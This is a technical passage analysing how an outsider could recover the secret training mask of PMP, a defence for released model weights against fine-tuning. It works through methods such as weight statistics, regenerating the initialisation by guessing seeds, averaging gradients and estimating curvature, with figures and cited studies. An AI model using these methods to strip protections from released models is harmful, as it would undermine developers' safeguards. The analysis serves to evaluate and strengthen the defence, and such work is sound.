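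PMP prevents this comparison by starting from a random initialisation that the developer doesn't publish. An outsider with only the released file must therefore try to tell trained weights from frozen ones by their values.

### Judging one weight at a time

Programs usually draw initial weights from a normal distribution centred on zero. A standard deviation of 0.02 is common for models like TinyLlama, though Wang and colleagues don't state theirs. Frozen weights keep this distribution. As a simple model of training, suppose that each trained weight starts from the same distribution and then receives an independent, normally distributed shift with standard deviation *s*. The trained weights then have the standard deviation

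σ = √(0.02² + s²)

which is larger than 0.02. Frozen weights are therefore more concentrated around zero, and the natural test is to call small weights frozen and large ones trained.

The best possible rule picks whichever label is more probable, given the weight's value and that 70% of all weights are trained. The evidence for "frozen" is strongest at zero, where the rule compares 0.3/0.02 for "frozen" with 0.7/σ for "trained". It can therefore pick "frozen" only if σ is above 0.047, which requires a shift of more than 0.042.

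With a shift of 0.02, σ is 0.028, and even a weight of exactly zero is more likely to be trained (62%) than frozen (38%). The best rule therefore labels every weight "trained" and is correct 70% of the time, the same accuracy as one could get without seeing the weights.

With a shift of 0.06, σ is 0.063, and the best rule classifies a weight as frozen if it lies between −0.0164 and 0.0164. This correctly identifies 59% of the frozen weights and wrongly includes 21% of the trained ones. The accuracy is 0.3 × 0.59 + 0.7 × 0.79, or about 73%. Only 55% of the weights classified as frozen are actually frozen.

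| Shift | Standard deviation of trained weights | Best accuracy | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.020 | 70% | 50.1% |
| 0.02 | 0.028 | 70% | 58% |
| 0.04 | 0.045 | 70% | 68% |
| 0.06 | 0.063 | 73% | 75% |
| 0.10 | 0.102 | 80% | 83% |

The last column uses the cut-off that maximizes balanced accuracy, which ignores how common each kind of weight is. Balanced accuracy rises above 50% well before ordinary accuracy improves, so the values contain some information about the mask even where they don't help to label a weight.

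AdamW usually changes a weight by no more than the learning rate in each update. Wang and colleagues raised the rate to 0.00002 over 2,000 updates, then lowered it along a cosine curve over another 18,000. If the curve ended at zero, a weight that always moved in the same direction could travel about 0.2, while one that moved randomly back and forth would typically end up only 0.0017 from its starting point. Real training lies between the two. If most of the movement in this short run was noise, the first row of the table applies, and looking at single values would be practically useless.

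*SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence from longer runs. Its small models, similar in design, were trained on about 10 billion tokens, roughly 60 times as many as in the PMP experiments. For one model, it reports a cosine similarity of 0.58 between all the initial weights and all the final ones (1 means proportional, 0 means unrelated). If the shifts were independent of the starting values, this similarity would equal the initial standard deviation divided by the final one. The typical shift would then be about 1.4 times the initial standard deviation, or 0.028 if that standard deviation is 0.02.

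That estimate is rough and probably somewhat too low. Models from different seeds also score about 0.3 on this measure, perhaps because their normalisation multipliers all start at 1, so part of the 0.58 is unrelated to the seed. Correcting for the multipliers raises the estimated shift to a little over 0.03, still below the 0.042 at which single values start to improve on 70%. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens, so their weights may well move further, and some layers will move more than others.

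A different initialisation could make the mask easier for an outsider to infer. Some programs discard any initial value more than a few standard deviations from zero. If the limit were 0.06, every released weight farther than that from zero must have been trained. With a shift of 0.06, the outsider could identify about a third of the trained weights with certainty.

### Pooling many weights

An outsider can learn much more about a whole layer than about any one weight in it. Suppose they measure every weight in units of the initial standard deviation, so that frozen weights have a variance of 1. Let *r* be the layer's mask ratio and *k* the size of the shift in the same units. Under the simple model of training above,

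average of the squares = 1 + rk²

average of the fourth powers ÷ 3 = 1 + 2rk² + rk⁴

The outsider can calculate both averages from the released weights and solve for the two unknowns. Let A be the first average minus 1, and let B be the second quantity minus 1 minus 2A. Then A is rk² and B is rk⁴, so the mask ratio is A²/B.

In the earlier case, the shift equals the initial standard deviation, so k = 1. The average square is 1.7 and the second quantity is 3.1, so A and B are both 0.7. The estimated ratio is 0.49/0.7 = 0.7, which is correct. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, the random error of this estimate is about 0.3 percentage points. The outsider therefore knows the layer's ratio almost exactly, even though no rule based on single values can label the weights better than calling them all "trained".

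This works because small differences add up over four million weights. But the precision depends on the shifts being normally distributed, and real shifts may not be. If some trained weights move a long way and others hardly move, the formula underestimates the ratio. An outsider could correct for this by training a small PMP model with a known mask and checking how far off the estimate is. They would also need to know the initial standard deviation, although there are only a few common choices.

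Knowing each layer's ratio can raise the score above 70% if some layers are mostly frozen, even though it doesn't show which weights within a layer are frozen. For example, if half of the weights are in layers with a ratio of 0.95 and half are in layers with a ratio of 0.45, calling the first half trained and the second half frozen would be right about 75% of the time.

Pooling is more useful when the mask freezes a recognisable group of weights together, and PMP's selection rule probably does this in the embedding table. The table has one row of weights for each token in the model's vocabulary. The model uses a row only when its token appears in the text, so if a token is missing from a batch, every weight in its row has a gradient of exactly zero. A batch of 32 sequences with 256 tokens each contains at most 8,192 different tokens, but TinyLlama's standard vocabulary has 32,000. At least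 23,808 rows therefore have zero gradients in the batch that determines the mask, and a rule that keeps the largest 70% of gradients will freeze all of them. These rows contain about 49 million weights, or 15% of the model's frozen weights.

Each row has 2,048 weights, which is enough to measure its variance to within about 3%. A trained row would stand out clearly from a frozen one if its weights had typically shifted by more than 0.008. An outsider who could find the frozen rows, and called everything else trained, would score about 74%, which is better than the single-value test does with a shift of 0.06. Nobody has tested this derivation, and it assumes that the mask covers the embedding table. It also wouldn't work for GPT-2, which uses the same table to produce its output, so every row gets a gradient from every batch.

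### Regenerating the initialisation

An outsider can recover the mask much more easily if they can recreate the initial weights. They run the developer's initialisation code with the right seed and subtract the result from the released weights. In a 32-bit file, the difference is zero for every frozen weight, but for a trained weight only if it has returned to its exact starting value. Even if the trained weights in a TinyLlama model had moved by only 0.0017, a few hundred of the 770 million would have done so, and the outsider would have nearly the whole mask.

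Wang and colleagues do not say whether their published seed of 42 determines the initial weights, the order of the training text, or both. Research teams use seeds differently. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) used a training program in which one seed sets both, whereas Tong and colleagues varied the initialisation seed and kept a separate seed for data order fixed.

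Even with the right seed, the outsider needs to match the software and hardware and create the layers in the same order. If these details are unknown, the outsider can try the alternatives. Twenty library versions, three kinds of hardware and five plausible ways of building the model make 300 combinations, and a computer can check each one quickly.

PMP also makes the right combination easy to recognise. Suppose the outsider checks 1,000 weights from a layer with a ratio of 0.7. With the correct initialisation, about 300 match exactly. With a wrong one, there would be about one accidental match in bfloat16 and almost certainly none in a 32-bit file. An ordinary model would have far fewer exact matches even with the correct initialisation, because training has moved nearly every weight. In a PMP model, the matches both confirm the guessed seed and show which weights are frozen.

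How hard it is to guess the seed depends on how the developer chose it. People often use memorable numbers such as 0, 42 or 1234, which an outsider would try first. A random 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a program testing a million per second would try them all in 72 minutes. At the same speed, trying every 64-bit seed would take more than 500,000 years, as long as the random number generator uses all 64 bits. A developer who wants to rely on PMP can therefore easily prevent this kind of guessing by choosing a long random seed and keeping it secret, which includes keeping it out of logs and published code.

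Weight decay, a common part of AdamW, can complicate the comparison because it shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whatever its gradient. Frozen weights do not change at all in Wang and colleagues' formula, but they will still shrink if a program sets their gradients to zero and leaves weight decay on. With a typical decay setting of 0.1, the learning rates in the PMP paper would shrink each frozen weight by about 2%. The outsider would no longer find exact matches, but would find hundreds of millions of weights at the same fraction of their initial values, about 98%, which is just as revealing.

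Over a long run, such a mistake could expose the mask to someone without the seed. With an average learning rate of 0.00015 over 500,000 steps, the same decay setting would shrink the frozen weights to less than a thousandth of their original size. An outsider could then identify them by their near-zero values, much as in a pruned model.

Releasing the model in lower precision gives only limited protection, because the outsider can round the regenerated weights the same way. In bfloat16, about 2% of the trained weights would match by accident if the typical shift were 0.0017, and fewer if it were larger. The outsider would still label more than 98% of all weights correctly. With the 4-bit format described earlier and a shift of 0.03, about 19% of trained weights would match by accident, and accuracy would fall to roughly 87%. A short training run with very small shifts would be much safer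 in 4 bits, since most trained weights would round to the same value as before training. A developer could also rearrange or alter the weights before release to break the comparison.

### How long an initialisation stays detectable

Training moves the weights of an ordinary model away from their initial values, but several experiments suggest that some trace of these values survives in the model's behaviour. *SeedPrints* presents a test for this, in which Tong and colleagues feed random inputs to two models and record the numbers in the last internal layer. They select the positions in that layer with the lowest average values in both models. For each position, they measure whether the inputs that give relatively high values in one model also tend to do so in the other. They then check whether these correlations are higher than random noise would produce.

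They trained 12-layer models from four different seeds, using the same text in the same order, and their test could distinguish the seeds. Comparing each trained model with its own initialisation gave *p*-values between 0.0000000004 and 0.0006, below their threshold of 0.01. (A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the models were unrelated.) Comparing trained models with the initialisations of other seeds gave values from 0.035 to 0.43, all above the threshold.

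The trace is very faint. Tong and colleagues also tracked how the tokens that the untrained model most favoured and disfavoured fared during training. The correlation with the model's initial preferences settled at about 0.006. For a single token over 10,000 random inputs, that is no larger than expected by chance, so the effect is visible only when averaged over many tokens or positions. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, they call the biases "weak in magnitude" but say they remain detectable throughout training.

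Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, examine where the trace comes from. They gave random text to untrained models and recorded which token each model predicted next. They used inputs of 1,024 tokens and a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion weights. With one seed, the model predicted the same token for about 6% of inputs, and with another seed it predicted a different token for about 10%. If all tokens were equally likely, each would come up about once in 50,000 inputs. Li and colleagues attribute this to the layers pushing different inputs towards a common direction, which depends on the initial weights.

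The preference was much weaker in a small LLaMA-style model, whose design is closer to TinyLlama's. Its favourite token accounted for less than 0.1% of predictions, and with both seeds it changed whenever the input length changed. *Transformers Are Born Biased* doesn't independently confirm the *SeedPrints* result, because the two papers share several authors and report the same *p*-values for trained models and their own initialisations.

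It is also unclear how long the trace lasts. The published *p*-values for comparisons with an actual initialisation come from models trained on about 10 billion tokens. Li and colleagues report successful tests on models with up to 500 billion tokens of further training, but they compared each model with the finished LLaMA-2-7B it descended from. That is a different and probably easier task, since the two models share everything the parent learned.

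Suzuki and colleagues found that a model's initial weights influence its generated text less as training goes on. They trained three models with a billion weights each on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the initial weights. They then trained classifiers on a million text samples from each model to identify which model had generated a text. A classifier that counted words and word fragments was right 38.0% of the time, and one based on a language model 39.9%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They also trained models on a trillion tokens and repeated the test at six points between 10 billion and a trillion tokens, and the models became harder to tell apart as training went on.

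These results don't contradict those of Tong and colleagues, who looked at internal values on random inputs. A trace could survive there after it had mostly disappeared from ordinary text. Nobody appears to have run either test on a PMP model, where the trace would probably be stronger because 30% of the weights keep their initial values.

These tests identify whole models and cannot label individual weights. Tong and colleagues' test is also of limited use for finding a mask because it requires the initial model to identify the seed. An outsider who has that model can find the mask directly by subtracting its weights from the released ones.

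## Can the mask be read from the model's gradients and curvature?

Anyone who downloads a model can feed text through it and calculate a gradient for every weight. A weight's released value is weak evidence of whether it was trained unless the outsider can recreate the initialisation, but its gradient measures how the loss would change if the weight moved. PMP fits the trained weights to the training text and never adjusts the frozen ones, so the loss may respond differently to changes in the two groups.

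Frozen weights still have gradients, so an outsider can't find the mask by looking for exact zeros. *FreezeNet* (2020) describes an earlier method of training a few weights and leaving the rest at their initial values, and notes that the backward calculation still uses the full matrix. PMP therefore avoids the flaw that *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* documents in a system that divides training between a trusted and an untrusted computer. The trusted computer mixed decoy rows with the real data, but the loss ignored the decoys, so their gradients were exactly zero. This let the untrusted computer tell which rows were real, even though the system had passed its privacy evaluation.

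### The detection claim

Wang and colleagues consider an adversary who observes gradients but does not know the mask, the mask ratio or how masking changes the distribution of gradient sizes. They claim that this adversary cannot reliably tell trained weights from frozen ones using gradient sizes from "a single or limited number of observations". As evidence, they plot gradient sizes for the two groups on one held-out input. The two distributions differ but overlap substantially, and Wang and colleagues argue that the difference is visible only after sorting the weights with the true mask.

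This claim is reasonable for an uninformed observer who sees one gradient. But a reader of the paper knows the default ratio and can study the distributions in a small PMP model of their own. The limit on observations is also hard to justify, because anyone who has the weights can calculate as many gradients as their compute allows.

The plot also omits the gradients closest to zero for readability. According to the caption, these come mostly from frozen weights, which may be the most useful thing an outsider could learn from the plot. Labelling those weights "frozen" and all others "trained" is more than 70% accurate if more than half of the near-zero group is frozen. Wang and colleagues don't report the group's size or how much of it is frozen, but if it contained 15% of all weights and 80% of it was frozen, the accuracy would be 79%.

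The embedding table probably explains part of this pattern. A single input of 256 tokens uses at most 256 of the 32,000 rows in TinyLlama's table, so nearly all the rows have a gradient of exactly zero. If the mask covers the table, the selection rule freezes at least 23,808 of these rows (about 74%), by the derivation in the previous section. An outsider could label the whole table "frozen" and everything else "trained" without calculating any gradients, and would correctly label roughly 73% or more of the model's weights. This would technically count as mask recovery, but it would reveal almost nothing about the other 94% of the model.

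### Averaging many gradients

The gradient from a single batch is a poor guide because it depends on the batch's text, and the next batch may push the same weight in the opposite direction. Each weight's gradient is a fixed mean plus noise that varies between batches. Averaging over N batches divides the variance of the noise by N, so the noise shrinks by a factor of √N. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026), a paper on training models to predict several tokens at once, applies the same rule to whole gradients. The squared length of a gradient averaged over M batches still includes 1/M of the noise variance, so one has to subtract that amount to estimate the squared length of the mean gradient.

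Here, one "noise unit" is the standard deviation of a given weight's gradient from batch to batch. Suppose a frozen weight has a mean gradient of 0.05 units. In one batch, the noise is 20 times as large as the mean. Averaging over 4,900 batches reduces the noise to about 0.014 units, so the mean is 3.5 standard errors from zero. If the true mean were zero, the average would be that far from zero only about once in 2,000 cases.

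The next table shows how well an outsider could tell frozen weights from trained ones if every frozen weight had a mean gradient of plus or minus 0.05 units and every trained weight had a mean gradient of zero. The mask ratio is 0.7, and the outsider uses the best possible cut-off.

| Batches averaged | Distance of frozen weights from zero, in standard errors | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 70% |
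| 100 | 0.5 | 70% |
| 400 | 1 | 72% |
| 1,600 | 2 | 82% |
| 4,900 | 3.5 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 99% |

The first two rows support Wang and colleagues, since a limited number of observations is useless here. But 4,900 batches of the size they trained on contain only 40 million tokens, about a quarter of the PMP training run, which ran on a single chip. The outsider also has to store a running sum and a running sum of squares for each weight, about 9 gigabytes in total for TinyLlama.

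Nobody has published the mean gradients of a PMP model, so 0.05 is only an illustration. If the true figure were half as large, the outsider would need four times as many batches. The means would also vary from weight to weight. If the frozen weights' means followed a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, the accuracy at 4,900 batches would be 84% instead of 95%, because many of those means would be too close to zero to detect.

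The noise may also be larger in models with more training. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) reports that gradient noise in language models with up to a billion weights grew as the weights moved away from their initial values. These experiments moved the weights at random instead of training them, so they are only suggestive. If the same happens in training, a mean gradient of a given absolute size is harder to detect in a model that has trained for longer.

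### Whether the trained weights have settled

The table relies on trained weights having a mean gradient of zero, as they do at the conditional optimum that PMP's theory assumes. If the model reaches that point, averaging the gradients should eventually reveal every frozen weight whose mean gradient isn't zero.

The PMP version of TinyLlama had a very short training run, so the gradients of its trained weights probably had not cancelled by the end. The learning rate also followed a cosine curve downwards, and as the rate approaches zero, weights stop moving whether or not their gradients have cancelled. The trained weights may therefore still have had sizeable mean gradients at release. Averaging over more data would measure the mean gradients of trained and masked weights accurately, but would not move them further apart. If the true means overlap, it will remain unclear whether some weights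 were masked, even with unlimited data.

In the plot that Wang and colleagues published, the near-zero gradients belong mostly to frozen weights. This seems to conflict with the theory, but both could be right because the plot shows gradient sizes on one input, where noise may be much larger than the mean. A frozen weight could have small gradients that usually have the same sign, while a trained weight has large ones that cancel out across inputs. Plotting gradients averaged over several thousand batches would show whether this happens, and Wang and colleagues could do this easily because they have both the models and the masks.

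Trained weights have a mean gradient of zero only on text like the developer's. On other text, their mean gradients can be nonzero however many batches an outsider averages. This isn't a problem for the PMP models, because SlimPajama-6B is public, but a company could keep its data private. Text generated by the model can't replace the private data, because the test couldn't then distinguish trained from frozen weights. If the model samples every token from its own predicted probabilities, the mean gradient is exactly zero for *all* weights, since no small change to the model can make its own output more probable on average.

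Weight decay should matter less. If AdamW settles where the gradient balances the decay, then at a typical decay setting of 0.1, a weight of 0.02 has a mean gradient of about 0.002 noise units. This is 1/25 of the signal in the example.

### Curvature

To explain why PMP works, Wang and colleagues assume that the loss curves more steeply along the frozen weights than along the trained ones, which suggests that curvature could be another signal of the mask. Their evidence for this assumption is the plot discussed earlier, which compares a random direction through the trained weights with one through all the weights.

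It is possible to work out what this would mean for single weights. Let T be the average curvature of the trained weights and F that of the frozen ones. Interactions between weights also affect the curvature along a random direction, but they are as likely to add to it as to subtract from it, so on average they cancel. The expected curvature is then T along a trained-only direction and 0.7T + 0.3F along a full-space direction of the same length. If the second is *r* times the first,

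F/T = (r − 0.7)/0.3

Frozen weights must average 4.3 times the curvature of trained weights if *r* is 2, and 31 times if *r* is 10. These multiples are large because frozen weights make up only 30% of the model, which limits their effect on its average curvature.

Wang and colleagues don't report *r*, and it can't be estimated reliably from the plot. They say they normalised both directions, but not to what length. If the length was 1, a displacement of 0.1 moved a typical weight by only about three millionths. Rounding the model to bfloat16, a standard format, changes the weights by roughly ten times as much, so a model this sensitive would probably break when saved that way. They more likely scaled each direction to the size of the weights it changed. The full-space direction is then longer, and an *r* of 10 implies a ratio of 21 instead of 31. But a displacement of 0.1 is then about a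 tenth of the weights' size, and the simple formula, which assumes constant curvature, may not hold that far.

A single random direction may also be unrepresentative. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (2026) measured the curvature of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, along eight thousand random directions on the SST-2 film reviews. The curvature ranged over eight orders of magnitude and was sometimes negative. Some of this range could be numerical error. If the paper used the standard formula, which divides by the square of the step size, an error of 0.001 in the loss would become an error of 100,000 in the curvature at its step size of 0.0001. Even so, one direction per group is weak evidence for a claim about averages.

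Training may have the opposite effect on the steepest directions. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) found that curvature tends to increase during training, even in a language model with seven billion weights. In their smaller test models, it rose again when the learning rate fell at the end. These findings are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, because curvature in the steepest direction can rise while the average over a billion weights falls. But they mean we can't assume that long training leaves the loss flat around the trained weights.

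High curvature is also not an established explanation for other defences against fine-tuning. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) examined whether several earlier methods worked by increasing curvature and concluded that they did not, partly because people could still fine-tune some of the protected models on unrelated tasks. A general increase in curvature should have made that difficult. The same objection applies to PMP, whose TinyLlama model still gained more than half as much from fine-tuning as the ordinary one.

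### Measuring curvature weight by weight

Even if frozen weights are steeper on average, an outsider still has to measure each weight's curvature. The full table of curvatures and interactions, called the Hessian, would have over a billion billion entries for TinyLlama. *Hessian of Perplexity for Large Language Models by PyTorch autograd (Open Source)* (2025) describes a way to estimate only the diagonal, which holds each weight's own curvature. The program draws a random sign for every weight, multiplies the Hessian by this list of signs without building the table, and then multiplies each entry of the result by the matching sign. Averaging over many of these probes gives an unbiased estimate for every weight, and the program needs to store only lists with one entry per weight.

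Each probe returns a weight's true curvature plus noise from its interactions with all the other weights. If the noise is ten times the curvature, it takes 1,225 probes for the curvature estimate to reach 3.5 standard errors. *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that the total noise variance over all weights has an upper limit that doesn't depend on model size, if the strengths of the Hessian's main directions fall off fast enough. The outsider may still need many probes, because the curvature of a single weight can be tiny too. In the extreme case, all the curvature lies along one direction that involves every weight equally. For TinyLlama, the noise in each probe would then be about 33,000 times a weight's own curvature, and labelling single weights would take billions of probes.

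The probes are also awkward to run because they need second derivatives, and Kalra and colleagues point out that some of the fast attention code language models rely on doesn't support these. Their own measure avoids the problem and takes fewer than ten forward passes, but it gives the curvature along only one direction. An outsider could restrict that direction to one matrix at a time and compare matrices, which might help to find mostly frozen layers but wouldn't show which weights within them were frozen.

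For models that predict probabilities, the average squared gradient on single examples approximates the curvature of each weight and takes less compute than the Hessian. *BayesQ* (2025), a paper on compressing models, describes this estimate as less noisy than the Hessian for classification. If every frozen weight really had 31 times the curvature of every trained weight, its gradients would typically be √31, or about 5.6, times as large. With normally distributed gradients, ten independent examples would then be enough to label more than 99.9% of the weights correctly.

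This is a problem for PMP because steeper frozen weights should be easier to find. It also conflicts with the published gradient plot, where frozen weights account for most of the smallest gradients. Both plots could still be right if a small minority of frozen weights are extremely steep and the rest are nearly flat. For example, the average would be about 31 if 1% of the frozen weights had a curvature of 3,100 and the rest were close to zero. Curvature would then expose those few weights but might mislead an outsider about the rest, although very small gradients could help identify them.

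### Repeating the selection rule

An outsider could instead try to reconstruct the mask the way the developer made it, by ranking all weights by the size of their gradients and keeping the top 70%. The rule and the type of text are both public, but the developer applied the rule to weights from early in the warm-up and never released those weights.

The stability test makes this approach more promising. If masks from successive batches have an IoU of at least 0.99, the choice of text hardly affects them. An outsider with the warm-up weights and similar text could reproduce the mask almost perfectly, so keeping the mask secret would depend entirely on withholding those weights.

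It isn't clear that the masks reached an IoU of 0.99. Suppose gradients during the warm-up were mostly noise, but the typical size of that noise varied between weights, often by a factor of ten. Masks from two batches would then disagree on about 17% of weights and have an IoU of about 0.78. An IoU of 0.99 would require gradients that were very consistent from batch to batch. If they weren't, the final mask contains some randomness from one particular batch, which would make it harder to copy. But in this example, an outsider who knew the typical size of each weight's gradient during the warm-up could still predict the mask correctly for about 88% of weights.

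Without the warm-up weights, the outsider has to apply the rule to the released model. Each weight's gradient depends on all the other weights, and training has since changed 770 million of them, so the ranking may have changed a great deal. The caption about near-zero gradients suggests that some of the ranking survives. *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks* (2021) offers weaker support for this. Its method picks the weights with the largest average squared gradients, and in some cases the same mask remained good enough for over 100,000 training steps. Even so, a new ranking at the end of training might select different weights.

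An outsider could also repeat the warm-up from their own random initialisation. This would probably show little about which weights PMP froze within a matrix, but it might freeze a similar proportion of each layer, because gradient sizes depend partly on the model's architecture. It would also show which rows of the embedding table the rule tends to freeze, since rare words are likely to be missing from any batch. To test all of this, Wang and colleagues would only have to compute a new mask from their released model and compare it with the real one. A random mask would have an IoU of about 0.54 with the real mask. No such test appears to have been published.

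### How accurate a mask would have to be

A partly correct mask may be enough for an outsider's purposes. Choi's *Secret Coordinates*, a student report from MIT, takes a useful approach to this issue for a different defence. In that defence, the developer uses a secret key to rewrite a model's weights so that they compute the same function but small, targeted edits become harder. An adversary may recover the key, approximate it or find a way around it, so Choi measures the key's value by comparing how much effort it takes to reach a given level of performance with and without it.

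This measure depends on the kind of edit. In a simple two-layer model with 2,048 internal features, an outsider who can only rescale single features would capture on average only about 0.1% of an edit that a partner could make exactly. An outsider who can change whole matrices does not have this limit, and Choi lists full fine-tuning among the attacks that the scheme does not protect against. Under PMP, outsiders without any key get more than half of the usual gain from full fine-tuning. The mask is of little value to someone satisfied with that level but may be very valuable to someone who needs the last few points. Wang and colleagues report scores but not the effort needed to reach a given score, so Choi's ratio can't be calculated for PMP.

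Mislabelling a frozen weight as trained is probably worse than mislabelling a trained weight as frozen. In the first case, an outsider will change the frozen weight during fine-tuning, which causes the damage according to PMP's theory. In the second, they will leave the trained weight alone. This may do very little harm, given the evidence from ordinary models that a random subset of weights is often enough for fine-tuning by reinforcement learning.

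An outsider might therefore do better to update only the weights they are most confident were trained. In the example with 1,600 batches, about 29% of the model's weights have an average gradient within half a standard error of zero, and 94% of those weights are trained. Updating only these would move 6% of the frozen weights, compared with 70% under a random mask that marks 70% of weights as trained. Yet as a guess at the whole mask, this selection is only 55% accurate, much worse than calling every weight "trained". A low accuracy score therefore doesn't show that the mask is safe.

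Wang and colleagues could measure how much the mask's accuracy matters by fine-tuning with the real mask after flipping 5%, 10% or 20% of its entries. An outsider would need a nearly perfect mask if performance fell quickly, but only a rough guess if it hardly changed. Nobody is known to have run this experiment either.

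## What else about training has been recovered from weights?

Researchers have inferred other withheld details from a model's weights, including the optimiser, the training data and the model it descended from. None of them looked for a training mask, but their work gives some idea of what an outsider needs to infer such details and how large a model the methods can handle.

### Training settings

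If an optimiser leaves a regular trace in the weights, one can learn to recognise it by training many networks with known settings and finding what those trained with the same optimiser have in common. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 image classifiers with about 20,000 to 390,000 weights each. They chose the settings at random, including the dataset, the optimiser and the initialisation method.

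In one of their methods, they took 3,000 networks that shared an architecture with 92,868 weights and discarded those that had failed to learn. They used 1,758 of the remaining networks to train a second program to predict the settings, and 880 to test it.

They then reduced each network to 480 statistics. They sorted its weights into 30 groups by layer and type, such as the filters of the first layer or the constants that a layer adds to its outputs (its "biases"). For each group they calculated eight statistics: the mean, the variance, a measure of asymmetry and five percentiles from the 1st to the 99th. They calculated the same eight for what they call weight gradients, which are unrelated to the loss and seem to be differences between neighbouring weights.

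The predicting program is a linear support vector machine, which learns one formula for each of the three optimisers in the experiment. The formula for Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW builds, multiplies each of the 480 numbers by a coefficient and adds up the products and a constant. The program adjusts the coefficients to give networks trained with Adam positive scores and all others negative scores, with as wide a gap as possible. For a new network, it predicts the optimiser whose formula gives the highest score.

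Finally, Eilertsen and colleagues ran the linear program on the 880 test networks, which had not been used to train it, and compared its predictions for six settings with the true values. A much larger program, a deep neural network that read the raw weights, predicted all of the settings fairly accurately except the batch size. The linear program was nearly as accurate for the dataset, the optimiser and the activation function (the simple function that a network applies to each neuron's output). Its coefficients indicate that most of the information about the optimiser was in the biases of the early, image-filtering layers, and that the dataset left its clearest trace in the filters of the first layer.

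A list of statistics gives little information about individual weights. The ten released weights in the earlier example have a mean of 0.039, a median of 0.07 and a variance of 0.033. Shuffling the weights would change none of these statistics, so an outsider could not use them to tell that the third weight was frozen. Like the pooled averages described earlier, they could only help an outsider estimate a layer's mask ratio.

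Eilertsen and colleagues also tried to predict settings from just 5,000 consecutive weights. The linear model did badly, but the deep network still did well, especially at recognising how the initial weights were drawn. The four initialisation options were easy to tell apart because they were very different. One set every weight to 0.1, and another used a standard deviation of 1, much larger than the remaining two would give. The trace of the initialisation faded fastest in the first and last layers, which suggests that weights there had moved furthest. If language models behave the same way, a PMP model's trained weights would be easiest to tell from its frozen ones in those layers.

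Later work showed that using the same random seed for every network can inflate such results. Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021), in *Hyper-Representations*, used image classifiers with 4,970 weights. From the raw weights, they identified the initialisation method with 91% to 96% accuracy, depending on the dataset, and the optimiser with 73% to 80%. But all these networks shared one seed, so those with the same initialisation method may have started from the same values, which a program could learn to recognise. In a controlled comparison on digit classifiers, the raw weights predicted the initialisation method much less accurately when the seeds varied. For networks with 100 weights, six initialisation methods and 100 seeds, accuracy was 39% from the raw weights and 47% with the best technique, against about 17% for guessing. An outsider who doesn't know a PMP developer's seed faces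 the harder case, where seeds vary.

Continuous settings were harder to recover than choices from a short list. Schürholt and colleagues' best technique explained only 37% to 49% of the variation in the learning rate, and less for most other continuous settings.

### Larger models and newer methods

These networks are tiny by current standards. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) reports that most methods that take a network's structure into account have handled only tens of thousands of weights. Its own method reaches 86 million by summarising neurons into layers and layers into larger blocks, which keeps the calculation manageable. TinyLlama is still about 13 times as large. The method also predicts properties other than training settings, such as how well a network will cope with new images or whether it contains a backdoor (a hidden response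 to a secret trigger), so the results don't show that training settings are recoverable at that size.

Another obstacle is that someone has to train all the example networks. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes large collections of trained networks, called model zoos, as the foundation of the field. *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025) avoids the need to build one by training a program to summarise weights from whatever models people have uploaded to Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. This program often did better than programs trained on purpose-built collections. The approach would help less with inferring a mask, since the outsider needs examples whose masks they know.

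The choice of optimiser appears to leave a visible trace in the weights of large pre-trained models. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) compares models pre-trained with AdamW and with Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts each matrix as a whole. The Muon models' matrices were closer to full rank, meaning they spread their effect more evenly over many independent directions. This difference might make it possible to guess the optimiser from a single released model, but the paper reports no test of this.

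A correct guess about training doesn't always come from the weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that a language model asked which dataset a network was trained on could name the right one based on which public datasets are popular, without interpreting the weights. Masks have the same problem, because calling every weight "trained" already scores 70%.

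### Training images

Some methods recover parts of the training data. In 2022, Haim and colleagues published a method for reconstructing training images from the final weights of a small classifier. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum, 2026) explains the method and extends it to other optimisers.

The method relies on a mathematical result about networks that sort examples into two classes. Under certain conditions, long training with gradient descent brings the weights close to a particular sum, up to an overall scale:

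weights = λ₁y₁g₁ + λ₂y₂g₂ + λ₃y₃g₃ + …

The right side has one term for each training image. In each term, *g* is the gradient of the network's output for that image, *y* is 1 or −1 depending on the image's class, and *λ* is a nonnegative multiplier. The outsider knows the left side. They start with random candidate images, calculate the right side, and adjust the images and multipliers until the two sides match. In the simplest case, a one-layer classifier trained on a single image, the gradient is the image itself, so the weights end up as a scaled copy of the image.

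Habani and colleagues assume an outsider who has the final weights and the architecture and knows the type of optimiser, but has no data, labels or earlier checkpoints. They tried to reconstruct training images from classifiers trained on 500 handwritten digits or small colour photographs. The reconstructions looked most like real training images after training with Muon, were coarser after ordinary gradient descent, and were largely unrecognisable after Adam. Whether Muon or gradient descent gave better reconstructions depended on the number of images and the architecture, but classifiers trained with Adam were consistently the most resistant to reconstruction.

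According to Habani and colleagues, the optimiser determines how much information about each weight the equation uses. With gradient descent, the right side has to match every weight. With Adam, the equation depends only on which weights are largest in absolute value and on their signs, which leaves too few constraints to determine the images. This is mildly reassuring for developers who use Adam or AdamW, though the researchers offer no formal guarantee of privacy.

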